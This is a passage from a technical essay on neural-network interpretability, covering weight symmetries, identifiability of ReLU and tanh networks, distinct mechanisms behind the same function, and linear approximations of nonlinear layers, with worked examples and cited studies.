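The residual stream has a symmetry of its own, which the normalisation steps partly hide. Before a layer reads the stream, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Doubling one gain and halving the weights that read that coordinate has no effect. Li and Shen remove this ambiguity by folding the gains into the matrices that come next. The remaining part of the normalisation depends only on the length of the vector, and rotation doesn't change length. So one can rotate the whole stream by an orthogonal matrix G, multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by G and every matrix that reads from it by Gᵀ:

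(W_read Gᵀ)(G W_write) = W_read W_write

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Li and Shen, like Theus and colleagues, convert it to RMSNorm by moving that subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

Once the gains are folded in, coordinate 300 of the residual stream is no more meaningful than any other direction. The equation above shows that changing the basis of the stream leaves virtual weights unchanged, since each is a product of a writing matrix and a reading matrix. They are still only determined up to a shared scale factor, because Li and Shen can also rescale the entire stream and let the normalisation undo it.

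A last symmetry comes from the softmax that turns the final scores into probabilities. Zhao and colleagues note that adding the same vector to the output weights of every token changes all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head's effect on the score of "Mary" is therefore arbitrary, but this symmetry does not change its effect on the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", which Wang and colleagues used.

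### Which measurements can a reader trust?

A quantity read from the weights is evidence about what the network computes only if the symmetries leave that quantity unchanged. Several popular measurements don't meet this condition, at least in some uses.

In a ReLU network, the size of a single weight is arbitrary. The toy network's largest weight by magnitude is −2, but it becomes −0.5 if you multiply h₂'s input weights and bias by 4 and divide its output weight by 4, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The length of a neuron's input vector multiplied by the length of its output vector is not arbitrary, because this rescaling doesn't change it. In an attention head, the size of Q is arbitrary but the size of QᵀK is not, because you can scale Q up and K down by the same factor without changing QᵀK.

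Cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in similar directions, is more reliable because positive scaling doesn't change the direction of a neuron's weights, and rotating the stream preserves the angles between directions. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) recommends lengths, cosines and angles between subspaces as summaries that don't depend on the rotation. Weight vectors should be compared after the gains are folded in, because the layer's response to the normalised stream depends only on the folded vectors. For example, if the gains are 1 and 10, the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0 before folding. After folding, they are (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the cosine is −0.98. Cosines between the queries of two tokens are uninformative, since M can change the angle between them to almost anything.

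Comparing directions in two models is riskier still, because each model's stream could have any rotation. Theus and colleagues first estimate a rotation that aligns the two streams, then match heads by their QK and OV products. But a rotation may not be enough to align them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that, under standard conditions, the last layers of two models with the same behaviour are related by an invertible linear map plus a shift. Such a map can stretch as well as rotate, so two directions with a cosine of 0.9 in one model may have counterparts with a quite different cosine in the other.

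Singular vectors are pairs of directions like those into which Franco and colleagues split the QK product. Applied to a single attention matrix, the same decomposition is unreliable. Suppose that

Q = [3 0; 0 1] and K = [1 0; 0 3]

with a semicolon between rows. The strongest direction of Q is the first coordinate, so the head seems to care mostly about that coordinate when it forms queries. But QᵀK is 3 times the identity matrix, and it treats both coordinates in the same way. The pattern in Q only offsets an opposite pattern in K. All that Q reliably reveals is which directions in the stream the queries respond to at all. The strengths of the pieces of QᵀK are safe, and their directions simply turn with the stream. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) applies this idea to detecting copied models, using signatures that survive when somebody transforms the query and key matrices.

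### Rankings based on gradients

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that a proposal by Barbiero and colleagues to define interpretability through symmetries doesn't explain how breaking a symmetry makes existing methods fail. It also argues that favouring symmetries that suit human readers could hide structure that affects behaviour. This second objection has little force against exact parameter symmetries, because two sets of weights related by one behave identically on every input. The first objection is fair, though experiments on gradients now partly answer it.

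A weight's gradient measures how quickly the model's loss, its error on some data, changes as the weight changes. Engineers often treat components with large gradients as important and remove those with small ones. In the two-neuron network, the output at x = 1 changes at a rate of 2 with respect to the first neuron's input weight and −1 with respect to the second's. After the rescaling, the rates are 0.2 and −1, so the second weight now has the larger rate in magnitude.

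In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) tested how rescaling a transformer's weights changes the ranking of its attention heads by gradient size. He rescaled each head in trained classifiers by a different factor, multiplying one matrix of a pair and dividing the other, and checked that no predicted label changed. He ranked the heads within each layer before and after rescaling. In the median of 66 tests, only one of the original top three heads remained in the top three. He also proved that if no head's gradients are zero, some choice of factors produces any given ranking.

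Rescaling the weights can greatly change the result of removing heads from a model. Kim removed the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients from ELECTRA, which had been trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The original and rescaled weights gave lists of 22 heads that differed in only four places. Removing the heads on the rescaled list left the model right 94.84% of the time, while removing those on the original list left it right 50.92% of the time, which is about as good as guessing. So there is no reason to trust the version that training produces. The gap between these results was the largest he found, and it took stronger rescaling than is usual in practice. Mild rescaling still produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task, but less than one point on film reviews.

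Rescaling left some measurements unchanged. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them gave the same top three in all 66 tests. So did multiplying the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient, because rescaling divides one by the same factor that it multiplies the other. Rescaling also cancels in the gradient-based shortcut to activation patching, which multiplies a gradient by a change in activation. But a ranking can be unaffected by rescaling and still be poor. Kim also ranked heads after rescaling each pair of matrices to equal size. This always selected the same heads from both versions, but removing those heads could still harm the model.

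Researchers have made this kind of mistake with sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. Some took low sharpness as a sign that a network would do well on new data. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing how well the network does (cited in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, 2026).

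### How arbitrary are the weights of a trained model?

One might reply that training doesn't pick at random among equivalent weights, so raw magnitudes may be fairly comparable in practice. There is something to this. Suppose a network computes uvx, where u and v are single weights, and let g be the rate at which the loss changes with the product uv. Training in very small steps changes u at the rate −gv and v at the rate −gu. The quantity u² − v² then changes at the rate

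2u(−gv) − 2v(−gu) = 0

so it never changes. If u and v start out about equally large and small, neither can become large without the other. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, study the general case. When u and v are two-by-two matrices, there are four independent symmetries but only three conserved quantities, and the symmetry without one is a rotation of both matrices together. Real training takes larger steps and usually adjusts them for each weight, so these laws hold only approximately.

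Kim's measurements agree with this. In the eight public models he examined, making the two matrices of a pair equally large required factors between 0.837 and 1.077, so one matrix was at most about 1.4 times as large as the other. In the rescaled two-neuron example, the first neuron's input and output weights differed by a factor of 150. Comparing the sizes of query matrices within one ordinary model will often give roughly correct results.

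But a published model may have been altered after training. Engineers who compress models by rounding their weights often first shift scale from one matrix to its neighbour, or rotate the residual stream, so that the rounding does less damage. Neither step changes the function the model computes, and the resulting weights may show no sign of either. The choice of scale also affects any further training. In Kim's tests, a plain gradient step with the same learning rate would have changed the products of the paired matrices, to a first approximation, by 10 to 23 times as much in the rescaled model as in the original.

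## Do networks that compute the same function use the same mechanism?

Reordering a network's neurons or rescaling their weights changes the neurons' labels and the scale of their activations, but not the steps of the computation. Two networks can also compute the same function by different steps, or compute different functions that agree on every input anyone has tried. Different weights give the same observed behaviour in all three cases, but the cases have very different consequences for someone trying to read a mechanism.

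### When does the function determine the weights?

Mathematicians call a network's weights identifiable if the only other weights that give the same function are those related to them by the familiar symmetries. For ReLU networks, these symmetries are reordering neurons and positive rescaling, and for tanh networks they are reordering neurons and sign flips.

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Sussmann proved in 1992 that a minimal network is identifiable. Minimal means that no smaller network computes the same function. The condition is necessary because two neurons with the same input weights and bias contribute

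v₁ tanh(z) + v₂ tanh(z) = (v₁ + v₂) tanh(z)

so the function determines only the sum of their output weights, and one neuron could do the work of both. Fefferman extended the result to deep tanh networks in 1994. As Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, summarise it, two such networks with the same function have the same number of layers, the same number of neurons in each, and the same weights up to order and sign. The theorem assumes a few generic conditions, which almost all weights satisfy.

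ReLU networks are harder because a ReLU neuron outputs zero for half of its possible pre-activations, which can hide whatever feeds into it. With one hidden layer, almost all weights are still identifiable. In 2020, Rolnick and Kording found a sufficient condition for identifiability in deeper networks that depends on where the neurons switch on.

In a network with two inputs, the boundary of a first-layer neuron, where its pre-activation is zero, is a straight line. The boundary of a second-layer neuron bends wherever it crosses one of these lines. Suppose the first-layer neuron has input weights w and feeds the second-layer neuron with weight v. When the first neuron switches on at its line, it adds vw to the slope of the second neuron's pre-activation. Someone who sees only the network's outputs can find both boundaries from the kinks in the function, measure the bend, and work out v up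 to the usual rescaling.

This works only if the boundaries cross, so Rolnick and Kording require every pair of neurons in adjacent layers to have boundaries that cross somewhere. They also require the boundaries to appear as kinks in the output, at least around the crossings, and rule out coincidences such as three lines meeting at one point. Under these conditions, their algorithm recovers the weights up to order and scale.

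Also in 2020, Phuong and Lampert studied networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. They proved that each such architecture has some setting of its weights that can be determined from the function on any small open region of inputs, if the alternatives are restricted to generic weights. But they proved only that such a setting exists, and a trained network may not have it.

### Hidden symmetries

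A hidden symmetry is a way to change the weights without changing the function that reordering and rescaling don't account for. For example, take one input x and the neurons

a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(−x), b = ReLU(a₂ − wa₁ − 1)

If x is positive, a₂ is zero and b is off for any w of zero or more. If x is negative, a₁ is zero, so w is multiplied by zero. The weight −w could be −0.1 or −1,000 and the network's output would be the same, because a₁ and b are never on together.

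In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) list this as one of four sources of hidden symmetry. Another is a neuron that never switches on, so small changes to its weights have no effect. A later layer can also erase distinctions that earlier layers made. Finally, the activations reaching a neuron may occupy only a flat slice of the available space, which leaves the neuron's weights undetermined in directions outside the slice.

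To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues measured functional dimension, the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function. The two-neuron network from the previous section, 2 ReLU(3x + 1) − ReLU(x), has six weights and biases but a functional dimension of four, because the function depends only on the positions of two kinks and the changes of slope there. In general, the maximum is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, because each neuron has one arbitrary scale. A network below the maximum has hidden symmetries. A network at the maximum has no continuous hidden symmetries, although other, isolated settings of the weights could still compute the same function.

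They sampled 5,000 random initialisations of each architecture, with as many inputs as neurons per layer. These are the shares that reached the maximum:

| Neurons per layer | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

So hidden symmetries become more common with depth and less common when the layers and the input widen together. When Grigsby and colleagues kept five inputs and widened only the hidden layers, hidden symmetries became slightly more common. They suggest that boundaries are more likely to cross in a space with more dimensions, while greater depth makes it more likely that neurons are dead or that later layers erase earlier distinctions. The networks were small and untrained, and the method can underestimate functional dimension, so the percentages are only weak evidence about a trained language model.

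In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (May 2026), Grillo and Montúfar proved that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights, so small changes to these weights leave them identifiable. An earlier proof by Grigsby and colleagues required every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the input. The new result also removes Phuong and Lampert's restriction to generic alternatives. But Grillo and Montúfar also found open sets of weights with hidden symmetries in networks from which no neuron can be removed. Sussmann's rule for tanh networks therefore fails for deep ReLU networks, where removing unnecessary neurons doesn't always make the weights unique.

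The other paper, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, shows how this happens. Here is a network with two inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), k = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 1)

Neuron k can only switch on when x₁ is above 1, so the output doesn't depend on h₁ switching on at 0. You could use h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) and k = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 0.5) and get the same output for every input. Any threshold for h₁ up to 1 works if you adjust the bias of k to match.

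Gegenfurtner and colleagues worked out all the symmetries of generic networks with two hidden layers, provided that the first has at least two neurons and is no wider than the input. Such a network has hidden symmetries exactly when the signs of the weights and biases entering the second hidden layer fit one of three patterns:

- some neuron has only negative ones, so it never switches on
- some neuron has only positive ones, so it never switches off and acts as a linear function
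- the weights from one first-layer neuron are all positive and everything else is negative, as in the example

If each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, their bounds imply that between 37.5% and 77% of networks with two neurons in each hidden layer are identifiable. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, about 99% are. An efficient algorithm can also determine whether two of these networks compute the same function.

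Identifiability is harder to establish for deeper networks. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed a network with three hidden layers in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own but all three together are not. Checking a network two layers at a time can therefore miss a symmetry. These theorems cover plain ReLU networks, not whole transformers.

### Two mechanisms for one function

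Moving the threshold of h₁ hardly counts as a new mechanism. But Gegenfurtner and colleagues found another symmetry, for the case where the second hidden layer has a single neuron, that changes more. Keep k = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 1) and replace the first layer with

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−x₂)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁, h₂ in the original | h₁, h₂ in the new version | k in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 0 | 1 |
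| 3 | −2 | 3, 0 | 5, 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −4 | 0, 0 | 3, 4 | 0 |

The outputs match for all inputs, not just these four. The original network removes the negative part of each input and then subtracts. The new one subtracts first and makes a correction if x₂ is negative. No test of the outputs could distinguish the two networks, but inspecting the weights does, and so does ablation. With inputs of 3 and 1, removing h₂ raises the original network's output from 1 to 2 and leaves the new one's at 1.

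Training can also produce different mechanisms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, in which the sum wraps round to 0 after 58. The networks learned to represent each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59.

One network, a standard transformer with one layer, used what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. It adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

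cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. The score for a candidate answer c is then cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

The other network had its attention fixed, so it couldn't use attention to multiply. Instead it averaged the two points. The average is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The line through this point and the centre of the circle depends only on the sum, so the network can find the answer by working out which thin slice of the disc the point is in. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm. It needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, and its score for c is

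|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and all the scores are close to zero. The network avoids this problem by using several circles with different values of w, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle generally aren't on another.

There is good evidence that the two networks use different algorithms. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the second network to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each input's representation. The pizza algorithm treats the two inputs alike, and the average similarity between the responses to the two inputs was 99.37% in the network with fixed attention, compared with 33.36% in the standard transformer. The weights that represent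 the numbers contain circles in both networks, so finding circles there does not show which algorithm a network uses.

Strictly speaking, these two networks compute different functions, because their scores differ even when their answers agree. Whether they use different mechanisms depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, about four apart in one case, and the groups together single out the right one. This description and a finer one that distinguishes the networks can both be correct, but explaining how the errors depend on a − b requires the finer one.

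### Many ways to match brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known warning about reading individual parts of a transformer. Myopic methods look at one component at a time. The task was to continue strings of brackets of several types, in which [()] is allowed and ([)] is not. The allowed strings form a Dyck language. A programmer would solve the task with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the end of a list and removing it when its partner arrives. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that look like a stack, with each position attending to the most recent unclosed bracket.

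Wen and colleagues asked which two-layer transformers solve the task perfectly for strings of any length. They assumed that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, the depth being the number of brackets open at that point. The answer, under some technical conditions, is an equation that they call the balance condition. Let e(open) and e(close) be the first layer's outputs for a matching pair, and e₁ and e₂ its outputs for any two closing brackets. Then

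(e(open) − e(close))ᵀ KᵀQ (e₁ − e₂) = 0

The difference between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket must be the same no matter which closing bracket attends to them.

A closed pair of brackets should have no effect on what comes next. Suppose each extra pair added a small vector r to the attention output. After n extra pairs the output would be v + nr, where v comes from the rest of the string. The layer then normalises this vector to a fixed length, and as n grows the result approaches r divided by its own length. The model would lose the information in v about which bracket is still open and start making mistakes. So r has to be zero, and the balance condition follows.

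The condition allows many attention patterns, even uniform attention, in which a position attends equally to everything before it, regardless of the brackets. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with uniform attention can handle strings of any length, and the ones they trained were more than 99% accurate.

To test whether ordinary training favors the stack, the researchers trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on similar strings, but most didn't have stack-like attention. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns on one test string was 2.20, or 2.27 without information about position, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. When the researchers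 fixed the first layer to represent only type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so the variety depends a good deal on the architecture.

They also proved that a single weight matrix can be uninformative. With high probability, you can make a large transformer with random weights approximate either of two given small transformers by setting different selections of its weights to zero, while any one matrix chosen beforehand ends up the same in both cases. This is possible because the large transformer has spare layers that only need to pass information along, and the chosen matrix can be in one of them. The theorem doesn't show that training produces such networks, but it rules out a general method for inferring what a transformer does from one matrix.

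Wen and colleagues say that their results do not contradict work that aims to understand a particular model at the circuit level. Looking at more than one component can reveal, for example, how far a model is from meeting the balance condition. With the simplified first layer, one can calculate this from the first layer's outputs and the second layer's weights.

### When networks agree only on the data

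The bracket models solved the task on strings like those in training, but their accuracy was far from perfect on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Models that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse on these long strings. Training the models with a penalty for changing their output when matched brackets were added to the front of a string made them more balanced and more accurate on long strings. The size of the balance violation, which is calculated from the weights, therefore helped to predict behaviour on inputs far outside the training data, while accuracy on short strings did not.

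Agreement on part of the input space sometimes guarantees agreement everywhere. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions under which two ReLU networks of the same architecture that agree on a limited set of inputs must have the same weights, up to the order and scaling of their neurons, and so must agree on all other inputs. This guarantee is hard to apply in practice. Phuong and Lampert's version requires agreement throughout an open region, which contains infinitely many inputs arbitrarily close together. A language model receives sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and these don't fill any such region.

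The identifiability theorems also require the networks' outputs to match exactly. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues show why approximate agreement isn't enough, with a counterexample that applies to almost every architecture in use. They describe a series of networks whose outputs approach zero for all inputs, while any weights that produce these outputs must keep growing. Later networks in the series have nearly the same outputs as a network with all its weights set to zero, but completely different weights. Two separately trained models agree approximately at best, so the theorems don't imply that they have similar weights or mechanisms.

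### Does non-uniqueness make weights unreadable?

The non-uniqueness objection is that nobody can claim to have found the real mechanism, because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. This is a strong objection to inferring a mechanism from behaviour. A model that matches brackets correctly may or may not use a stack, and a network that adds correctly may use the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm. Non-uniqueness is also a good reason not to compare two networks weight by weight, or to assume that a mechanism found in one will be in another trained on the same task.

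The fact that different mechanisms can compute the same function is a much weaker objection to reading one network's mechanism from its weights. Programs can sort a list in many ways, but someone with the source code of a sorting program can still find out which way it uses. Similarly, a second network that computes k from x₁ − x₂ doesn't stop us from finding out how the first one works.

The reader has to look at the whole network and separate what it does internally from what affects its output. In the original network, h₁ switches on at x₁ = 0, but the output does not depend on this threshold. In small networks like this one, the signs of the weights show this. Nobody has a comparable test for all deep networks, so a careful description of a large one may well include details that make no difference to its output.

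Circuit analysis can also produce more than one valid explanation of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, as the toy network does for inputs of 0 and 1. They found that it contained many circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and that there was more than one valid way to label a given circuit's neurons as logic gates.

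They then tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested whether changing an intermediate value in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network. This is a more serious problem than having many networks with the same function, because the standard tests can't narrow the explanations to one even for a single network.

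The toy network has a simple version of the labelling problem. Its neuron h₁ counts the inputs that are on. You could label it "at least one input is on" by treating 1 and 2 as yes, or "exactly one input is on" by treating only 1 as yes. Both labels fit all four inputs. Under the second, the output appears to copy h₁ and h₂ appears to have no role, but this leaves out the −2h₂ term in the output. You can detect the omission by reading the output weights or by ablating h₂ with both inputs on.

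Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Researchers could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it, or they could add stricter criteria to narrow the candidates. The choice between explanations matters for predicting behaviour on new inputs whenever the explanations disagree about those inputs. The weights rule out some candidates but don't always determine a single description, partly because they can be split into parts in several ways. In the toy network, "at least one input is on" and "the number of inputs that are on" are both reasonable descriptions of h₁ as long as the inputs are 0 or 1. If an input can be 3, neither is right, and h₁ is the sum of the inputs when that sum is positive.

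## How do the inputs decide what a nonlinearity does?

The toy network's output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on and 0 otherwise, and no linear function matches it on all four input combinations. But if the inputs are never on together, the output always equals x₁ + x₂. If at least one input is on in every case, the output always equals 2 − x₁ − x₂. Both formulas are linear, but x₁ raises the output in the first and lowers it in the second, although the weights are the same. If all four combinations are equally common, x₁ raises the output as often as it lowers it, and the best linear fit is constant.

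The neuron h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) accounts for the difference. When the inputs are never on together, h₂ is always zero. When at least one input is always on, the pre-activation is never negative, so the ReLU has no effect and h₂ is simply x₁ + x₂ − 1.

### One neuron, three sets of inputs

Most neurons lie between these extremes, and a straight line describes them only approximately. Suppose a ReLU neuron's pre-activation z has a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The line az + b that fits ReLU(z) with the smallest average squared error has the usual regression slope, which is the covariance of ReLU(z) and z divided by s². Write p(z) for the Gaussian density. Its derivative is p′(z) = −(z − m)p(z)/s², so

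a = ∫ ReLU(z) (z − m)/s² p(z) dz = −∫ ReLU(z) p′(z) dz = ∫ ReLU′(z) p(z) dz

The last step is integration by parts. ReLU′(z) is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the final integral is the probability that the neuron is on:

a = P(z > 0) = Φ(m/s)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t.

Signal engineers have used this kind of result for decades to study amplifiers that distort. *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems* (Demir and Björnson, 2020) traces it to a 1952 technical report by Julian Bussgang and shows that for a zero-mean Gaussian input, the slope is the average derivative of the nonlinearity. Bussgang's proof assumed a zero mean. *Using the Best Linear Approximation With Varying Excitation Signals for Nonlinear System Characterization* (Fakhrizadeh Esfahani, Schoukens and Vanbeylen, 2016) extends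 his theorem to other means and notes that the slope then depends on both the mean and the variance of the input.

Take the neuron ReLU(x − 1) and give it inputs with a standard deviation of 1 and three different means:

| Mean of x | Mean of x − 1 | Slope of the best line | Average output | Output variance the line explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.999 | 3.00 | 99.98% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 73% |
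| −2 | −3 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.9% |

The 73% is the variance of the line's output divided by the variance of the neuron's output. The line has slope 0.5, so its output has variance 0.25. The neuron's output has a mean square of 0.5 and a mean of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, so its variance is about 0.341, and 0.25/0.341 is about 0.73.

With an input mean of 4, the neuron acts as a linear function and outputs x − 1. With a mean of 1, it is on for half the inputs and off for the rest. With a mean of −2, it does almost nothing. A reader who knows only the input weight of 1 and the bias of −1 cannot tell which case applies.

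The neuron with a mean of −2 does almost nothing on average, but it still switches on for about one input in 740. Its output varies little, and a line explains less than 1% of that variation. If the rare inputs that switch it on matter and the output weight is large, the slope of 0.001 is a misleading summary.

A neuron's average effect and its nonlinearity are therefore different things. Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, proposed a measure of nonlinearity that takes both a network and an input distribution. For one neuron, it is the square root of

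(average squared derivative × input variance) / output variance

The nonlinearity coefficient is a function's root-mean-square slope times the standard deviation of its input, divided by the standard deviation of its output. On Gaussian inputs it equals 1 for a linear function and is higher for any other. For ReLU(x − 1), with x of variance 1, it rises from 1.0006 to 1.21 to 2.58 as the mean of x falls from 4 to 1 to −2. The neuron is therefore most nonlinear at a mean of −2, where its output is almost always zero.

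Trained networks contain both nearly linear and strongly nonlinear units. Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *From Alexnet to Transformers*, ran 50,000 images through well-known vision models and scored how far each activation function was from linear on the inputs it received. In ResNets, whose residual connections add a layer's input to its output, the scores fell into two groups, one of them close to perfectly linear. The leading vision models became more linear on average until 2020, but the vision transformers that followed were the most nonlinear of all. These results depend on the choice of score, because the share of variance that a line explains did not consistently agree with the paper's score.

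### When inputs move together

A real neuron reads many inputs. If it has input weights w and bias b, and the inputs have means μ and covariance matrix Σ (which holds each input's variance and each pair's covariance), then

m = w · μ + b and s² = wᵀΣw

For Gaussian inputs, the slope formula depends only on these two numbers. We get w and b from the weights and μ and Σ from the data.

The covariances can matter as much as the means. Consider ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where each input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the inputs are independent, the neuron is on half the time. If they are always equal, the pre-activation is always 0, so the neuron always outputs 0, however large its weights are. Each input's own statistics are the same in both cases. Partial correlation has a milder effect. For correlation ρ, the pre-activation has variance 2 − 2ρ, so a neuron with a threshold, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1),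 is on for 24% of inputs when they are independent and for only 1.3% when ρ is 0.9.

Correlations also complicate the step from single neurons to a layer. Demir and Björnson write a unit's output as the linear part plus a remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with the input, which makes it tempting to treat as noise, but the input determines it completely. Two units with related inputs generally have related remainders, and Demir and Björnson warn that engineers often ignore this and can make large errors. A pair of neurons shows how large. If x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

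ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + |x|/2

A line explains 73% of the variance of each of the two neurons, and the remainder, |x|/2, is the same for both. If the next layer subtracts one neuron from the other, the remainders cancel and the result is x, which a line explains perfectly. If the next layer adds them, the linear parts cancel and the result is |x|, of which a line explains nothing. The "pizza" algorithm that some networks use for modular addition depends on absolute values like this one. So a layer may not be mostly linear even if every neuron in it is.

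A connection between ReLU neurons in consecutive layers passes on a change in the input only when both neurons are on. If each neuron is on for half of the inputs, the two could be on together for anywhere from none to half of the inputs.

These calculations are easiest when the inputs are Gaussian. Suppose instead that x is 1 or −1 with equal probability. It has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so by the formula ReLU(x − 1) would be on 16% of the time. But the pre-activation is always 0 or −2, so the output is always 0. *Bussgang revisited* (2024) notes that the best slope can still be calculated from the actual input distribution, but it generally no longer equals the probability that the neuron is on. Demir and Björnson add that without Gaussian inputs, the best linear prediction of one unit's output may also involve the inputs to other units.

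### Fitting a polynomial to a whole layer

Belrose and Rigg (2025) used these formulas in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* to approximate entire MLP layers. They wanted features of the model rather than of its data, for the same reasons that some researchers distrust sparse autoencoders. They still needed some information from the data, so they kept only its means and covariances and assumed a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian is the maximum-entropy distribution for those statistics, meaning it assumes the least beyond them.

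Write the layer as W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. If x is Gaussian, so are all the pre-activations, and their means and variances follow from the weights. The slope formula then applies to each neuron, and the best linear fit to the whole layer is

W₂DW₁x + constant

where D is a diagonal matrix. For ReLU, its entries are the probabilities that each neuron is on. For GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2, they are average derivatives, which also have an exact formula. Anyone who simply deleted the nonlinearity and multiplied the matrices would get W₂W₁, which treats every neuron as a wire.

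In the toy network, D contains the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that h₁ and h₂ are on, and the effect of x₁ on the output is p₁ − 2p₂. So x₁ raises the output, on average, if h₂ is on less than half as often as h₁. For Gaussian inputs with the same means and variances as the four equally common combinations, p₁ is 0.92 and p₂ is 0.5, so the effect is −0.08. The true value for the four combinations is 0, so the Gaussian assumption causes a small error.

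A linear fit misses interactions between inputs, such as the one that makes the toy network's output fall when both inputs are on. Belrose and Rigg also fitted quadratics, treating each product of two inputs as an extra input to the regression. On inputs of 0 and 1, the toy network's output is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so a quadratic can fit it exactly, while a linear fit explains none of its variation.

They tested the method on a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. They modelled the images as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit. Early in training, a linear function fitted the network fairly well. Between about 500 and 4,000 steps, the linear fit got sharply worse, while the quadratic fit hardly changed. At the end of training, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.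 They measured this on synthetic images drawn from the mixture, so the figure doesn't directly measure the fit on real digits, though people find the two kinds of image hard to tell apart.

An approximation can match a network's outputs on typical inputs and still misrepresent what the network responds to. Belrose and Rigg tested for this by finding the directions in image space that most affect the linear approximation's ten digit outputs and erasing them from the test images. Erasing four of the 784 dimensions brought the original network's accuracy below 50%. Erasing ten brought it close to chance, though a person could still read the digits. The approximations' accuracy fell at almost the same rate. Belrose and Rigg take this as evidence that the approximation captures the network's behaviour on unusual inputs. The result is good evidence that the network depends on these ten directions,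 since erasing ten arbitrary ones would be unlikely to reduce accuracy so much. But it is weak evidence about images that are unusual in other ways.

Higher-degree fits quickly require much more computation. A quadratic in 784 inputs has about 307,000 products, and the exact regression would need a table with 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore computed only the linear fit exactly. For the quadratic, they started from the solution for a simpler Gaussian and improved it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. They consider cubic fits infeasible for large layers, and concede that their approach is of little use if the best quadratic is a poor fit. They suggest transformers as future work. Other researchers avoid approximation by training layers that are quadratic from the start.

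### Replacing GPT-2's MLP layers with linear maps

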